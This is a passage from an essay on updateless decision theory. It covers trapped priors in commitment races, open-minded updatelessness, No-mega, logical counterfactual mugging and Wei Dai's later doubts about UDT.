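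If you always hold firm, you win $10 from each predictor and lose $100 to each stubborn negotiator. Giving way to anyone who holds firm gains you nothing from either type. If your prior is that 95% of negotiators are predictors, always holding firm has an expected value of 0.95 × $10 − 0.05 × $100 = $4.50, so you adopt that policy. Then you meet someone who is holding firm. She must be stubborn, since a predictor would have given way to you. An agent who conditioned on her holding firm would give way and lose nothing, but you hold firm and lose $100.

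That would be a reasonable price if 95% of negotiators really were predictors. If only half are, you lose $45 on average. If you meet someone who has adopted your policy for the same reason, each of you is stubborn from the other's point of view, and you both lose $100.

An agent could have allowed for this by starting with a more cautious prior, but Soto replies that any prior covers only some possibilities. The world is complicated, especially when it contains other agents reasoning about this one, and he thinks an agent will exhaust the possibilities it has considered long before it knows enough to commit itself forever.

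One commenter thought Soto had the problem backwards, and that a trapped prior is a fault in how someone updates. On this view, agents race to commit themselves because they fear that learning about their rivals will weaken their position. An updateless agent has no such fear, because it has already decided how to respond to whatever it might see. This seems right about the value of learning about rivals, but it doesn't help if the agent chose its responses using a poor guess about who those rivals would be.

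Soto also addresses a view he attributes to Yudkowsky, that superintelligences would surely be clever enough to agree on an outcome that couldn't be improved for one of them without harming another. He grants that expecting superintelligences to solve problems that look impossible to us is usually sensible. But updateless agents with different priors may adopt very different policies, each best by that agent's own prior, and he had seen no convincing argument that most superintelligences would converge on beliefs that let them coordinate.

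### Possibilities the agent had not considered

Macé, Clifton and Kollin, in *Open-minded updatelessness*, consider an agent whose prior omits some possibilities because it has never thought of them. They worry that early AI systems might rush to commit to a policy before their rivals do, and later become aware of something that would have made them prefer a different one. They propose that when an agent becomes aware of a new possibility, it should revise its prior to include that possibility and then reconsider its commitment using the revised prior.

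Suppose you commit to paying Omega before you have ever thought of No-mega, the predictor who rewards people for refusing to pay Omega. Later you hear about No-mega and decide that you were always equally likely to meet either predictor. Under your revised prior, refusing is the better policy, so an agent that follows Macé and colleagues' proposal drops its commitment to pay.

You changed your mind because your original prior left something out, whereas conditioning would have meant ruling something out. You still give heads a probability of one half, even after seeing the coin land tails, and you would still pay if you thought No-mega had always been very unlikely.

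However, the two kinds of change can be hard to tell apart. Suppose you first hear of Omega when it tells you that the coin landed tails and asks for $100, so you learn of the game and its result at the same moment. To follow the proposal, you would have to work out what probability you should have given to Omega's game before you heard of it, without letting the result influence you. You would also have to do this for any other predictors you can now imagine, and people who don't want to pay could probably imagine more of them to justify refusing.

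This kind of open-mindedness also wouldn't stop the weekly payments in Demski's example, because the second visit doesn't make you aware of a possibility you had missed. Demski's agent stops paying because it conditions on old observations. But the longer it waits before conditioning, the longer it pays, and if it conditions too soon, it may refuse to pay Omega the first time.

### Mathematical facts

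An updateless agent also needs to decide what to do with mathematics it already knows. In logical counterfactual mugging, Omega uses the 10,000th digit of pi instead of a coin. You don't know the digit. Omega tells you that it is even and asks you for $100. It says that if the digit had been odd, it would have given you $10,000, provided you were the sort of agent who pays when the digit is even.

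You can describe a consistent world in which a coin that landed tails landed heads instead, but not one in which an even digit of pi is odd. If the universe is deterministic, though, the coin couldn't have landed heads either. You failed to predict the coin because you lacked information, and the digit because you hadn't done the calculation.

If you evaluate policies using all the mathematics you know when you choose, you assign probability zero to an odd digit and refuse to pay. You pay only if you use the probabilities you had before you knew the digit, when odd and even seemed equally likely. But you can't set aside everything you have learned about mathematics, because you need some of it to work out what each policy is worth and how Omega's prediction depends on you.

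LessWrong's article mentions logical inductors, which assign probabilities to mathematical claims and revise them over time, as a proposed solution. The agent could perhaps use the probabilities from an early stage as its prior, but it would have to choose which stage. A very early stage would give poor probabilities for many other claims, and by a late stage the agent might already know the digit. This problem is much like choosing Demski's cutoff.

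The difficulty is smaller in a two-sided version. Whatever the digit is, Omega tells you whether it is odd or even, asks for $100, and pays you $10,000 if you would have paid on being told the opposite. The opposite message would be false, but your decision algorithm would still respond to it in a definite way. You get $9,900 if you always pay and nothing if you always refuse, so you can prefer paying without caring about an impossible world. In the one-sided version, only an agent in a world where the digit is odd could receive the prize.

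Dai himself is no longer confident that UDT is a step toward the right theory. In *UDT shows that decision theory is more puzzling than ever* (2023), he suggested that MIRI may have made a mistake by presenting FDT as a clear advance. He thought philosophers might have been more interested to hear that this line of thinking had raised a whole set of new problems beyond the old dispute over Newcomb's problem.

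One of these problems concerns the selfish values that troubled him in Bomb. UDT can't express them, and he says they are not reflectively consistent. Another concerns how to define what would follow if an algorithm gave a certain output. FDT leaves this open, and it is unclear whether any definition would lead to reasonable decisions.

Dai's list also includes a problem for people who want to use UDT themselves. The theory treats every agent's decisions as well-defined mathematical problems. But humans can't look up their own source code, so it is unclear how they should judge whether their choices are correlated with anyone else's. As far as Dai knew, nobody had definitively solved any of the problems on the list. By then he had mostly moved from decision theory to metaphilosophy.
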